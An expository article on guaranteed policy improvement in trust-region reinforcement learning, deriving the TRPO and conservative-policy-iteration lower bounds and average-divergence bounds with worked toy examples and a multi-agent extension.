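# Guaranteed policy improvement in trust-region reinforcement learning, for one agent and for cooperating agents

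## Background: policies, advantages, divergences and cooperative games

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from rewards how to act in an environment. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and it learns by replacing one policy with another that earns more reward. Trust-region methods restrict each update to policies close to the current one. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015), which introduced the algorithm TRPO, proved a lower bound on the new policy's performance. The bound implies that an exact version of the method never makes the policy worse, a property called monotonic improvement.

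Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021) showed in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that cooperating agents can lower their shared reward even when each takes a sensible trust-region step, and that updating the agents one after another restores a guarantee of improvement. Both results depend on a few definitions.

### One agent

The standard model of the environment is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, a distribution $\rho_0$ over starting states, a transition probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ for the next state, a reward $r(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

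A toy example illustrates all the formulas. A robot starts in the kitchen of a two-room flat. At every step it picks the action "kitchen" or "hall", and at the next step it is in the room it picked. Picking the kitchen gives a reward of 1, and picking the hall gives 0.

A **policy** $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$. Suppose the robot tosses a fair coin in each room to choose between its two actions, so every probability is 0.5.

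The **discount factor** $\gamma$ weights a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 ten steps ahead is worth about 0.35 now.

**Return.** The expected return of a policy is the average discounted sum of its rewards:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

The coin-tossing robot earns 0.5 per step on average, and the discount weights add up to $1/(1-0.9) = 10$, so its return is 5. (Schulman and colleagues write $\eta$ for $J$ and let the reward depend on the state alone, which changes nothing of substance.)

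**Value function.** This is the expected return from a given state onward:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\, r(s_0, a_0) + \gamma\, r(s_1, a_1) + \gamma^2\, r(s_2, a_2) + \cdots \;\big|\; s_0 = s \,\big]$$

Here it is 5 in both rooms, since the robot's prospects do not depend on where it stands.

**Action value.** $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on:

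$$Q_\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P}\left[V_\pi(s')\right]$$

Picking the kitchen is worth $1 + 0.9 \times 5 = 5.5$ and picking the hall is worth 4.5.

**Advantage.** The difference between the last two quantities measures how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state:

$$A_\pi(s,a) = Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s)$$

The kitchen has advantage $+0.5$ and the hall $-0.5$. Advantages always average to zero when weighted by the policy's own probabilities, so a policy can improve only by shifting probability towards actions with positive advantage.

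**State distribution.** The last ingredient is how often, with discounting, the policy visits each state:

$$\rho_\pi(s) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t P(s_t = s \mid \pi)$$

The robot always starts in the kitchen and is there half the time afterwards, so the kitchen gets $1 + 0.5 \times 9 = 5.5$ and the hall gets 4.5.

These two numbers add up to 10 rather than 1, so $\rho_\pi$ is not strictly a probability distribution; Kuba and colleagues call it "improper". Other authors multiply by $1-\gamma$ and work with 0.55 and 0.45. Either convention works, but switching between them changes formulas by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$. Schulman and colleagues use both in the TRPO paper. They define the unnormalised version, but for sampling they write a sum over states as $1/(1-\gamma)$ times an expectation, which makes sense only for the normalised one. From here on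 $\rho_\pi$ is unnormalised, and an expectation over $s \sim \rho_\pi$ means a sum with those weights.

If the robot picks the kitchen with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5 in both rooms, its return rises from 5 to 6, and its visits change to 6.4 for the kitchen and 3.6 for the hall. This shift in visits does no harm here because the two rooms are equally good places to be. In general, though, a policy that chooses better actions in familiar states may also lead the agent into states where it does badly. Experience gathered with the old policy reflects the old visits, and how misleading it is depends on how far the policy has moved.

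### Measuring how far a policy has moved

In each state a policy is a probability distribution over actions, so the distance between two policies starts from the distance between two distributions. Trust-region theory relies on two measures. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

The total variation distance between the old policy $p = (0.5, 0.5)$ and the new policy $q = (0.6, 0.4)$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1$. This means we can run both policies with linked random numbers so that they choose different actions only 10% of the time.

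The Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence is the expected log ratio of the two distributions, under the first of them:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

For the same pair, the KL divergence is $0.5\ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5\ln(0.5/0.4) \approx 0.0204$. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.0201, so the order matters, though very little when the distributions are this close. KL divergence has no upper limit, whereas total variation never exceeds 1. KL divergence is infinite if the second distribution gives zero probability to an outcome that has positive probability under the first.

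Either measure gives one number per state. To get a single number for a whole policy, we can take the largest value over all states, as Schulman and colleagues do in their theorem, or an average.

Pinsker's inequality connects the two measures. In its usual form, as in *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024), it reads

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}(p,q) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)}$$

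For the robot, the right-hand side is 0.101 and the true distance is 0.1, so the inequality is nearly exact. The bound is looser for distributions that are far apart. It gives no information once the KL divergence reaches 2, because the right-hand side is then at least 1 and the total variation distance never exceeds 1. Some authors define total variation without the factor of one half, which changes how the formula looks. *On f-Divergences* (2018) gives it as $\tfrac{1}{2}|P-Q|^2 \le D(P\|Q)$, where $|P-Q|$ is twice the total variation distance. This is the same inequality, and its constant is the best possible.

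The TRPO paper has a weaker form, $D_{\mathrm{TV}}^2 \le D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, without the factor of one half. For the robot, this gives a distance of at most 0.143. A proof that uses the weaker form is still valid, but its penalty for a given KL divergence is twice as large as necessary, so it permits smaller steps than the sharp inequality would.

### Several agents

A cooperative Markov game extends the decision process to $n$ agents. At each step every agent $i$ picks its own action $a^i$, and the list $\mathbf{a} = (a^1, \dots, a^n)$ is the joint action. The next state and the reward depend on the joint action, and all agents receive the same reward. Kuba and colleagues assume that the agents choose independently once the state is given, so the joint policy is a product:

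$$\boldsymbol{\pi}(\mathbf{a} \mid s) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi^i(a^i \mid s)$$

Return, value, action value and advantage are defined as before, with the joint action replacing the single action. The product form excludes some joint behaviour. For example, two agents cannot always go the same way while going left half the time and right the other half, unless something they both observe determines the direction.

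Suppose two agents act independently and each changes its action probabilities from $(0.5, 0.5)$ to $(0.6, 0.4)$. The probabilities of the four joint actions go from 0.25 each to 0.36, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.16. The KL divergence of the joint policy is the sum of the individual divergences, 0.0408. For total variation, the sum of the individual distances, 0.2, is only an upper bound, and the joint distance is 0.11. Probability ratios, meaning the new probability of an action divided by the old, multiply. Each agent's ratio for its favoured action is 1.2, so the joint ratio for the pair is 1.44. With ten such agents it would be 6.2, even though each agent's policy had changed by the same amount as before.

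Kuba and colleagues let every agent's policy depend on the full state, but in most applications an agent sees only part of it. The usual model is then the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, in which each agent receives a local observation and chooses actions based on its own history of observations and actions. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, counts policies to show how much harder this makes the problem. A fully observable problem with two states and two agents, each with two actions, has 16 deterministic joint policies. If each agent instead receives one of two local observations per step, then over five steps it has 31 possible observation histories to plan for, which gives about two billion policies per agent and more than $10^{18}$ for the pair.

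This gap matters for everything proved about cooperative Markov games. Amato remarks that theoretical results in multi-agent learning mostly concern the fully observable case. He also objects to the common shortcut of training agents with local histories on value estimates that depend only on the true state. Such estimates can be badly wrong. In a classic test problem, a tiger is behind one of two doors, and the agents can listen for it before opening one. The true state never changes while they listen, so a value that depends on the state alone stays the same even as they learn where the tiger is.

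Centralised training with decentralised execution makes the shortcut possible. During training, usually in a simulator, the learning algorithm may use any information, including the true state and the other agents' actions and policies. After training, each agent acts only on its own history. According to Amato, this is the most common arrangement in the field, though nobody has formally defined it. It is often combined with parameter sharing, in which every agent uses the same network, with the same weights, as its policy.

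### What monotonic improvement promises

Number the successive policies $\pi_0, \pi_1, \pi_2, \dots$ The promise is

$$J(\pi_{k+1}) \ge J(\pi_k) \quad \text{for every } k.$$

Expected returns of 5, 5.2, 5.2 and 6 over successive updates satisfy the guarantee of monotonic improvement, but 5, 7 and 6.9 violate it because the last update lowers the return, even though the sequence ends higher than it began. $J$ is the true expected return, which experimenters can only estimate from a limited number of episodes, so a small dip in a learning curve does not refute the guarantee, nor does a smooth rise prove it. An update may also lower the value of some states, as long as the average return from the starting distribution does not fall.

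The inequality also doesn't require any minimum speed of learning, so even an algorithm that never changes its policy satisfies it. This matters in practice, because Schulman and colleagues concede that with the penalty their theory recommends, "the step sizes would be very small".

The inequality does not guarantee a good end point either. If rewards are bounded, returns that never fall must level off, but possibly well below the best achievable. For example, suppose two agents earn 1 if both go left, 2 if both go right and nothing if they differ. Once both go left, neither can gain by switching alone (a Nash equilibrium), and they may stay there permanently without violating the inequality. In *FACMAC*, Peng, Rashid and colleagues (2020) produced a similar trap with continuous actions. Reward rises only along a narrow path on which both agents must move together, and an algorithm that adjusted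 each agent with the other's action held fixed got stuck within 200,000 steps. In the September 2026 edition of his textbook, Amato says he knows of no method for Dec-POMDPs that learns a globally optimal joint policy from experience without a model of the environment.

Policy improvement does not guarantee safety, because the return includes only what the reward function measures. If the reward function does not penalize collisions, a policy that collides more often but finishes sooner counts as an improvement. Amato treats safe learning as learning under added constraints. He describes a method by Gu and colleagues that keeps each agent's expected cost below a threshold while the return improves monotonically. Because the threshold applies to an average, individual violations are still possible.

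### Two benchmarks

Most experiments on multi-agent trust regions use one of two test suites. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first, SMAC, a set of small battles in the video game StarCraft II. A separate agent controls each allied unit and sees only what lies within that unit's sight range. The allied army has between 2 and 27 units, the game's scripted AI controls the enemy, and the score is the share of battles won.

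Peng and colleagues introduced Multi-Agent MuJoCo, which divides the joints of a single simulated robot, such as a running half-cheetah with six motorised joints, among several agents that have to move the body together. The actions are continuous, each agent observes only part of the robot, and the score is the average return per episode.

*Multi-agent Coordination via Flow Matching* (2025) still used Multi-Agent MuJoCo in late 2025, in versions with two, three and six agents. SMAC has held up less well. *SMACv2* (2022), which proposed a more random successor, tested policies that could see only the agent's number and the time step. On several SMAC maps, they won as often as policies with the normal observations. A high win rate on those maps is therefore poor evidence that agents have learned to react to one another. Amato also cites a review by Gorsane and colleagues of 75 papers on cooperative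 learning. A third of the papers gave no measure of uncertainty, and scores for the same algorithm on the same SMAC map differed substantially from paper to paper. A narrow lead on SMAC is thus weak evidence that one algorithm is better than another.

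## The lower bound on policy improvement

An agent has to use experience from its old policy to estimate whether a new policy would get more reward. This estimate can be wrong because the new policy visits different states. Trust-region theory puts an upper limit on the error, so if the predicted gain is larger than that limit, the new policy is guaranteed to be better.

### The performance difference identity

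The starting point is an exact formula for the difference between the returns of any two policies, which Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved by adding up advantages along a trajectory. Call the old policy $\pi$ and the new one $\tilde\pi$. Let the agent follow $\tilde\pi$, but score each of its actions by the advantage under $\pi$. On average over the next state, that advantage is

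$$A_\pi(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + \gamma V_\pi(s_{t+1}) - V_\pi(s_t)$$

Now multiply by $\gamma^t$ and sum over all steps. The value of each state after the first enters twice with opposite signs, once as the "next state" of one step and once as the "current state" of the following step, so it cancels. Only the rewards and the value of the starting state remain:

$$\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}_{\tilde\pi}\big[A_\pi(s_t,a_t)\big] = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}_{\tilde\pi}\big[r(s_t,a_t)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[V_\pi(s_0)\big] = J(\tilde\pi) - J(\pi)$$

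Grouping the terms by state instead of by time step gives the form that the rest of the theory uses:

$$J(\tilde\pi) = J(\pi) + \sum_s \rho_{\tilde\pi}(s)\,\bar A(s), \qquad \bar A(s) = \sum_a \tilde\pi(a \mid s)\, A_\pi(s,a)$$

Here $\bar A(s)$ is the expected advantage of the new policy in state $s$. For the robot in the two-room flat, picking the kitchen with probability 0.6 gives an expected advantage of $0.6 \times 0.5 - 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.1$ in either room. The discounted visits add up to 10, so the return rises by $10 \times 0.1 = 1$, from 5 to 6, as before.

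If $\bar A(s)$ is at least zero in every state, the new policy cannot be worse than the old one, however different the two are. Classical policy iteration relies on this when it switches to the action with the highest advantage in every state at once. But as Schulman and colleagues point out, an algorithm that works with estimated advantages will almost always leave some states where $\bar A(s)$ is negative. The outcome then depends on how often the new policy visits those states, which is hard to know before running it. Kakade and Langford quote a standard result that if value estimates are wrong by up to $e$, the greedy policy based on them can lose up to $2\gamma e/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an error of 0.1 can lead to a loss of 1.8.

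### The surrogate objective

The identity needs the new policy's state distribution, and the agent has data only from the old one. The surrogate objective simply substitutes the old distribution:

$$L_\pi(\tilde\pi) = J(\pi) + \sum_s \rho_\pi(s)\,\bar A(s)$$

Subtracting this from the identity gives the error of the substitution:

$$J(\tilde\pi) - L_\pi(\tilde\pi) = \sum_s \big(\rho_{\tilde\pi}(s) - \rho_\pi(s)\big)\,\bar A(s)$$

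Each term in the difference between $J$ and $L_\pi$ multiplies the change in visits to a state by the expected advantage there. Both factors are zero when the new policy equals the old one, and for a small step both grow in proportion to the step, so their product grows with the square of the step. $L_\pi$ and $J$ therefore agree to first order, meaning that they have the same value and slope at the old policy.

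A small example shows how the surrogate can mislead. An agent starts in state $s_0$, where "stop" ends the episode with reward 0 and "go" leads to $s_1$ with no reward. In $s_1$, "good" ends the episode with reward 1 and "bad" ends it with reward $-1$. The discount factor is 0.9. The old policy chooses "go" with probability 0.1 and always chooses "good", so its return is 0.09. Its advantages are $+0.81$ for "go", $-0.09$ for "stop", 0 for "good" and $-2$ for "bad". It visits $s_0$ with weight 1 and $s_1$ with weight $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$.

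Suppose we move a fraction $b$ of the way towards a policy that always goes and always picks bad. The new policy goes with probability $0.1 + 0.9b$ and picks bad with probability $b$. Its expected advantage is $0.81b$ in $s_0$ and $-2b$ in $s_1$. With the old visits, the predicted gain is

$$L_\pi(\tilde\pi) - J(\pi) = 1 \times 0.81b - 0.09 \times 2b = 0.63b$$

But an agent that goes more often also reaches $s_1$ more often, with weight $0.09 + 0.81b$, and there it now makes mistakes. The true gain is

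$$J(\tilde\pi) - J(\pi) = 0.81b - (0.09 + 0.81b) \times 2b = 0.63b - 1.62b^2$$

The surrogate is highest at $b = 1$, where the predicted gain is 0.63, but the actual return there falls by 0.99, from 0.09 to $-0.9$. The new policy is better than the old one only for $b$ below about 0.39. The actual gain is largest at $b$ of about 0.19, where it is 0.061.

*Policy Optimization Through Approximate Importance Sampling* (2019) gives another exact formula for the same error. It keeps the old state distribution and multiplies the change in action probabilities by the change in action values. In the example, the new policy raises the probability of going by $0.9b$, and the value of going falls by $1.8b$ because of the mistakes that follow, so the product is again $1.62b^2$. The error arises because the surrogate values each action as if the agent would keep following the old policy afterward.

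For the kitchen robot the surrogate is exact, because the expected advantage is the same in both rooms.

### Conservative policy iteration

First-order agreement guarantees that a sufficiently small step that improves $L_\pi$ also improves $J$, but it gives no indication of how small. Kakade and Langford answered this for one kind of update. Their algorithm, conservative policy iteration, finds a policy $\pi'$ that usually picks actions with large advantages, but instead of switching to it, the algorithm mixes it with the old policy:

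$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) = (1-\alpha)\,\pi(a \mid s) + \alpha\,\pi'(a \mid s)$$

They proved a lower bound on the return of the mixture. In the slightly weaker and simpler form that Schulman and colleagues give, it reads

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) \ge L_\pi(\pi_{\text{new}}) - \frac{2\gamma\epsilon'}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^2, \qquad \epsilon' = \max_s \left|\sum_a \pi'(a \mid s) A_\pi(s,a)\right|$$

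The proof treats the mixture as a random choice at each step, where the agent follows $\pi'$ with probability $\alpha$ and the old policy $\pi$ otherwise. Until the agent first follows $\pi'$, its states have the same distribution as under $\pi$, so the surrogate is correct. The surrogate can be wrong only when the agent follows $\pi'$ more than once, which has probability of order $\alpha^2$ for small $\alpha$.

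The update in the example is a mixture of this kind, with $\alpha = b$ and $\epsilon' = 2$. The penalty is $360b^2$, and the bound guarantees improvement for $b$ below 0.00175, which is about 220 times stricter than necessary. The bound is this loose because it must hold for every decision process with the same $\gamma$ and $\epsilon'$, including ones where a single diversion does damage for the rest of an endless episode. In the example, the episode ends after at most two steps. Kakade and Langford remark that a two-state process can be built on which their original bound is exact for all $\alpha$, but they do not give the process.

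Their guarantee also requires that the agent can restart from a chosen distribution of states, preferably a fairly uniform one. Every update improves the return from that distribution, but they say that it cannot in general improve the return from the real starting states as well. They chose this measure because an ordinary policy gradient gives almost no weight to states that the current policy rarely visits. In one of their examples, gradient ascent reduces the share of visits to an important state from 0.2 to as little as $10^{-7}$, and learning stalls on a long plateau.

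### The bound for general policies

Mixtures are awkward in practice. A neural network cannot easily represent a blend of itself and another network, and after many updates the agent would have to store a whole collection of policies. Schulman and colleagues removed the restriction in the main theorem of the TRPO paper. Let $\alpha$ be the largest total variation distance between the two policies in any state, and let $\epsilon$ be the largest advantage in absolute value over all states and actions. Then for any two policies

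$$J(\tilde\pi) \ge L_\pi(\tilde\pi) - \frac{4\gamma\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^2$$

This bound is Theorem 1 in the paper. Conservative policy iteration chooses at random between the old policy and a candidate policy at each step. The proof replaces this choice with a coupling, which runs two random processes on shared random numbers so that they agree as often as possible.

1. **Couple the actions.** In every state, draw a pair of actions with linked random numbers, so that $a$ has distribution $\pi$, $\tilde a$ has distribution $\tilde\pi$, and they differ with probability at most $\alpha$.

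2. **Bound the expected advantage.** The advantages of $\pi$ average to zero under $\pi$ itself, so $\bar A(s)$ equals the expected value of $A_\pi(s,\tilde a) - A_\pi(s,a)$. This difference is zero when the actions agree and at most $2\epsilon$ when they do not. Hence $|\bar A(s)| \le 2\alpha\epsilon$.

3. **Couple the trajectories.** Run both policies from the same start with the same random numbers. The probability that they have agreed on every action before step $t$ is at least $(1-\alpha)^t$, and in that case they are in the same state at step $t$. The two expectations of $\bar A(s_t)$ can therefore differ only through runs with an earlier disagreement, which have probability at most $1-(1-\alpha)^t$. In those runs each expectation is at most $2\alpha\epsilon$ in size, so the gap at step $t$ is at most $4\alpha\epsilon\,(1-(1-\alpha)^t)$.

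4. **Sum over time.** Weighting by $\gamma^t$ and adding up gives

$$|J(\tilde\pi) - L_\pi(\tilde\pi)| \le 4\alpha\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\alpha)}\right) = \frac{4\gamma\epsilon\,\alpha^2}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma(1-\alpha))} \le \frac{4\gamma\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^2$$

One factor of $\alpha$ comes from step 2 and the other from step 3. An error requires the two policies to disagree twice, first in a way that brings the agent to a different state, and then again in that state. In the example, the agent goes when the old policy would have stopped, and then picks bad.

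The constant is 4 here and 2 for mixtures because of step 2. A mixture's expected advantage is exactly $\alpha$ times that of $\pi'$, while for general policies we know only that the expected advantage is the difference of two advantages, each possibly as large as $\epsilon$. Later papers do not always keep the two cases separate. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites Schulman and colleagues for a bound with a 2, but defines the constant through the largest single advantage, for which the coupling proof gives 4. Schulman and colleagues give a second proof that expands the effect of a change in the transition matrix as a series. The leading term is the surrogate gain, and the remainder satisfies the same bound, including the 4.

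### Why the penalty has to be quadratic

In the example, $\epsilon$ is 2 because of the advantage of the bad action, and the largest distance between the policies is $b$, in state $s_1$. The coefficient is $4 \times 0.9 \times 2 / 0.01 = 720$, so the theorem guarantees a gain of at least

$$0.63b - 720b^2$$

This is positive for $b$ below about 0.0009, so the bound still guarantees improvement for small steps, even though its coefficient is more than 400 times the true one of 1.62. Halving the step halves the predicted gain but divides the penalty by four, so the gain exceeds the penalty once the step is small enough, whatever the two coefficients are. The size of the penalty coefficient affects only how small the step has to be.

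If the penalty were proportional to the step, taking smaller steps would not help. The lower bound would be $0.63b - kb$, which is positive for all $b$ when $k$ is below 0.63 and for none otherwise. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Counteracts Delayed CSI in Multi-Satellite Systems* (2026) repeats the coupling proof for a satellite communication problem and makes the same observation about a linear bound that it reaches partway through and has to refine.

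This matters for the version of the theorem that uses KL divergence. Since $D_{\mathrm{TV}}^2 \le D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, Theorem 1 implies

$$J(\tilde\pi) \ge L_\pi(\tilde\pi) - C\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}^{\max}(\pi,\tilde\pi), \qquad C = \frac{4\gamma\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}^{\max}$ is the largest KL divergence in any state. Usually KL divergence is itself roughly quadratic in the size of a small step, and nothing is lost except a constant. In the example, however, the old policy never picks bad. The KL divergence in $s_1$ is $-\ln(1-b)$, which is about $b$ rather than $b^2$. The penalty is then about $720b$ against a gain of $0.63b$, and the KL form cannot guarantee improvement for any mixture, even though the total variation form can.

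Total variation is symmetric, so Pinsker's inequality still holds if we swap the two policies inside the divergence, as *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) explains. But here the swap makes the divergence infinite, because the new policy sometimes takes an action that the old one never took.

### From a lower bound to monotonic improvement

The theorem turns into an algorithm by maximising the lower bound. At iteration $i$, define

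$$M_i(\pi) = L_{\pi_i}(\pi) - C\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}^{\max}(\pi_i, \pi)$$

and let $\pi_{i+1}$ be the policy with the highest $M_i$. At $\pi_i$ itself the divergence is zero and the surrogate is exact, so $M_i(\pi_i) = J(\pi_i)$. Therefore

$$J(\pi_{i+1}) \;\ge\; M_i(\pi_{i+1}) \;\ge\; M_i(\pi_i) \;=\; J(\pi_i)$$

The first inequality follows from the theorem, and the second holds because $\pi_{i+1}$ maximises $M_i$. This is a minorise-maximise (MM) argument. At each iteration, the algorithm builds a function that never exceeds the objective and equals it at the current policy, then maximises that function. The expectation-maximisation algorithm in statistics is also an MM algorithm.

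The algorithm chooses its own direction, and in the example it would only raise the probability of going, without mixing in the bad action. That direction has a surrogate slope of 0.9, and near a probability $p$ of going, the KL divergence of a change $c$ is about $c^2/(2p(1-p))$. The best step is then $0.00125\,p(1-p)$, which raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.10011. The algorithm therefore needs about 3,500 updates, each with freshly computed advantages, to raise the probability from 0.1 to 0.9 in a problem with two decisions. No update lowers the return, but the steps are so small that practical TRPO replaces the theoretical penalty with a fixed limit on the divergence.

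### What the argument assumes

Schulman and colleagues assume that the algorithm has the exact value of every advantage. In the example, that includes the advantage of the bad action, which determines $\epsilon$. The old policy never takes that action, so experience gathered with that policy contains no information about the action's advantage.

*Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (Achiam, 2016) shows how errors in the estimated advantages weaken the lower bound. If the estimates in state $s$ are wrong by up to $c(s)$, the bound needs an additional penalty of $2c(s)$ times the total variation distance in that state, weighted by how often the old policy visits it. In the example, with an error of up to $c$ in both states, this penalty is $1.98\,c\,b$. If the estimated gain is $0.63b$, the bound can't guarantee improvement at any step size once $c$ is above about 0.32. Smaller steps protect against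 the shift in state distribution, but they don't protect against bad estimates, because the penalty for estimation error shrinks only in proportion to the gain.

Kakade and Langford handled this by simulation. Their full algorithm estimates the average advantage of the candidate policy from restarts and stops if the estimate is too close to zero. Let $\tau$ be the accuracy with which it can find the best candidate, and $R$ the largest reward, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and $R$. With high probability, every update raises the return by at least $\tau^2/(72R)$, and the algorithm stops within $72R^2/\tau^2$ rounds. For $R = 1$ and $\tau = 0.1$, the gain per update is at least 0.00014 and the algorithm runs for at most 7,200 rounds.

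The guarantee can therefore hold despite sampling noise, provided that the samples are numerous and nearly unbiased. *A Fast and Reliable Policy Improvement Algorithm* (2016) likewise notes that conservative policy iteration may fail to improve the policy when evaluation errors are very large, but that enough simulated runs from the current state control these errors. Most deep reinforcement learning uses learned value functions, which are a harder case. According to *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025), their approximation errors can corrupt updates even with infinite data, because the function class may not contain the true values. The same paper notes that no version of conservative policy iteration with function approximation retains the improvement guarantee at every step.

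Both $\epsilon$ and the divergence in Theorem 1 are maxima over the whole state space, including states the agent has never seen. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) states the MM argument with total variation in place of KL. It calls the maximum divergence intractable in large state spaces and uses the largest value in the sample instead. This value may be lower than the true maximum but never higher, so the step it permits may be too large.

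The theorem uses the maximum divergence over states, and the average over visited states alone cannot bound it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* with a one-line construction. Suppose two policies differ in only one state, where their KL divergence is 1, and the old policy reaches that state with probability $p$. The average divergence is then $p$, which can be arbitrarily small, while the maximum stays at 1.

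The argument does not require the maximisation to be solved exactly. The second inequality in the MM chain holds for any new policy with $M_i(\pi_{i+1}) \ge M_i(\pi_i)$, so an optimiser may stop early as long as it has not made the lower bound worse. It may also search a restricted class of policies, such as those that a particular neural network can represent. Achiam points out that the old policy belongs to this class and has a gain of zero, so the best policy in the class has a gain of at least zero. A poor optimiser therefore slows learning without breaking the guarantee. But the optimiser still has to compute $M_i$ correctly, which requires the exact advantages and the maxima over states.

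### Bounds with an average divergence

The average divergence cannot replace the maximum in Theorem 1, but a different derivation gives a bound that uses the average. Achiam published this bound in 2016. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) then introduced a method for learning under safety constraints, with the bound as its theoretical basis.

The derivation starts again from the exact error, the sum over states of the change in visits times $\bar A(s)$. This sum is at most the total absolute change in visits multiplied by the largest $|\bar A(s)|$. The new step is a limit on the change in visits:

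$$\sum_s |\rho_{\tilde\pi}(s) - \rho_\pi(s)| \;\le\; \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma} \sum_s \rho_\pi(s)\, D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\tilde\pi,\pi)[s]$$

In each state that the old policy visits, the new policy diverts the agent with a probability equal to the total variation distance. Each diversion removes weight from one path and adds it to another, which accounts for the factor of 2, and its effects last for at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ discounted steps. States that the old policy never visits contribute nothing. The resulting bound is

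$$J(\tilde\pi) - J(\pi) \;\ge\; \sum_s \rho_\pi(s)\left[\bar A(s) - \frac{2\gamma\,\epsilon_{\tilde\pi}}{1-\gamma}\, D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\tilde\pi,\pi)[s]\right], \qquad \epsilon_{\tilde\pi} = \max_s |\bar A(s)|$$

The constant 2 and linear penalty in this bound can't be compared directly with the constant 4 and squared penalty in the earlier one, because $\epsilon_{\tilde\pi}$ and $\epsilon$ are different quantities. $\epsilon_{\tilde\pi}$ is the largest *expected* advantage of the new policy, which shrinks to zero as the new policy approaches the old one. Step 2 of the coupling proof shows that it is at most $2\alpha\epsilon$. Substituting this limit gives the earlier coefficient, $4\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, now multiplied by the product of the maximum and average distances instead of the maximum squared. *Transductive Off-policy Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) states a bound of this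 mixed kind, extended to data from a third policy.

In the example, $\epsilon_{\tilde\pi}$ is $2b$, and the total variation distances, weighted by visits, add up to $0.9b + 0.09b = 0.99b$. The penalty is $35.6b^2$, which permits steps up to $b \approx 0.018$, about twenty times as large as Theorem 1 permits. A factor of ten comes from the averaging, because the agent makes few decisions in the short episode, and a factor of two comes from using the actual expected advantage instead of its upper limit.

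The guaranteed improvement disappears if we make the bound easier to compute. Since $\epsilon_{\tilde\pi}$ depends on the candidate policy, Achiam's 2016 algorithm replaces it with the fixed value $\epsilon$, the largest advantage of any action. This makes the penalty linear in the size of the policy change. In the example, the penalty is $35.6b$, far above the gain of $0.63b$. The penalty also exceeds the gain in every other direction. Raising only the probability of going, for instance, gives a gain of 0.9 per unit of change and a penalty of 36. The algorithm would therefore keep the old policy forever, satisfying its guarantee of non-decreasing returns without ever improving the policy.

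| Lower bound | Penalty in the example | Guarantees improvement for |
|---|---|---|
| Exact error of the surrogate | $1.62b^2$ | $b$ below 0.39 |
| Average divergence, with $\epsilon_{\tilde\pi}$ | $35.6b^2$ | $b$ below 0.018 |
| One maximum and one average divergence | $71b^2$ | $b$ below 0.009 |
| Conservative policy iteration | $360b^2$ | $b$ below 0.0018 |
| Theorem 1, total variation | $720b^2$ | $b$ below 0.0009 |
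| Theorem 1, KL divergence | about $720b$ | no step |
| Average divergence, with fixed $\epsilon$ | $35.6b$ | no step |

Bounds that contain the square root of an average KL divergence have the same problem, because the divergence is quadratic and its square root is linear. One example is the finite-horizon bound in *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025), whose coefficient uses a fixed limit on the advantages.

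Even the better form keeps one maximum over states, in $\epsilon_{\tilde\pi}$, and *Align and Filter* (2026) identifies this term as what makes the bound difficult to optimise exactly. The penalty arises because the bound uses the old policy's value function to evaluate the new policy. Achiam's general theorem allows any function of the state in its place. If we insert the *new* policy's value function, the penalty vanishes and the bound becomes an equality, but this would require evaluating every candidate policy from scratch.

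The average-divergence bound also limits how much a policy can lose when an algorithm restricts the average KL divergence to at most $\delta$, as practical TRPO does. Achiam and colleagues show that the return then falls by no more than

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_{\tilde\pi}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

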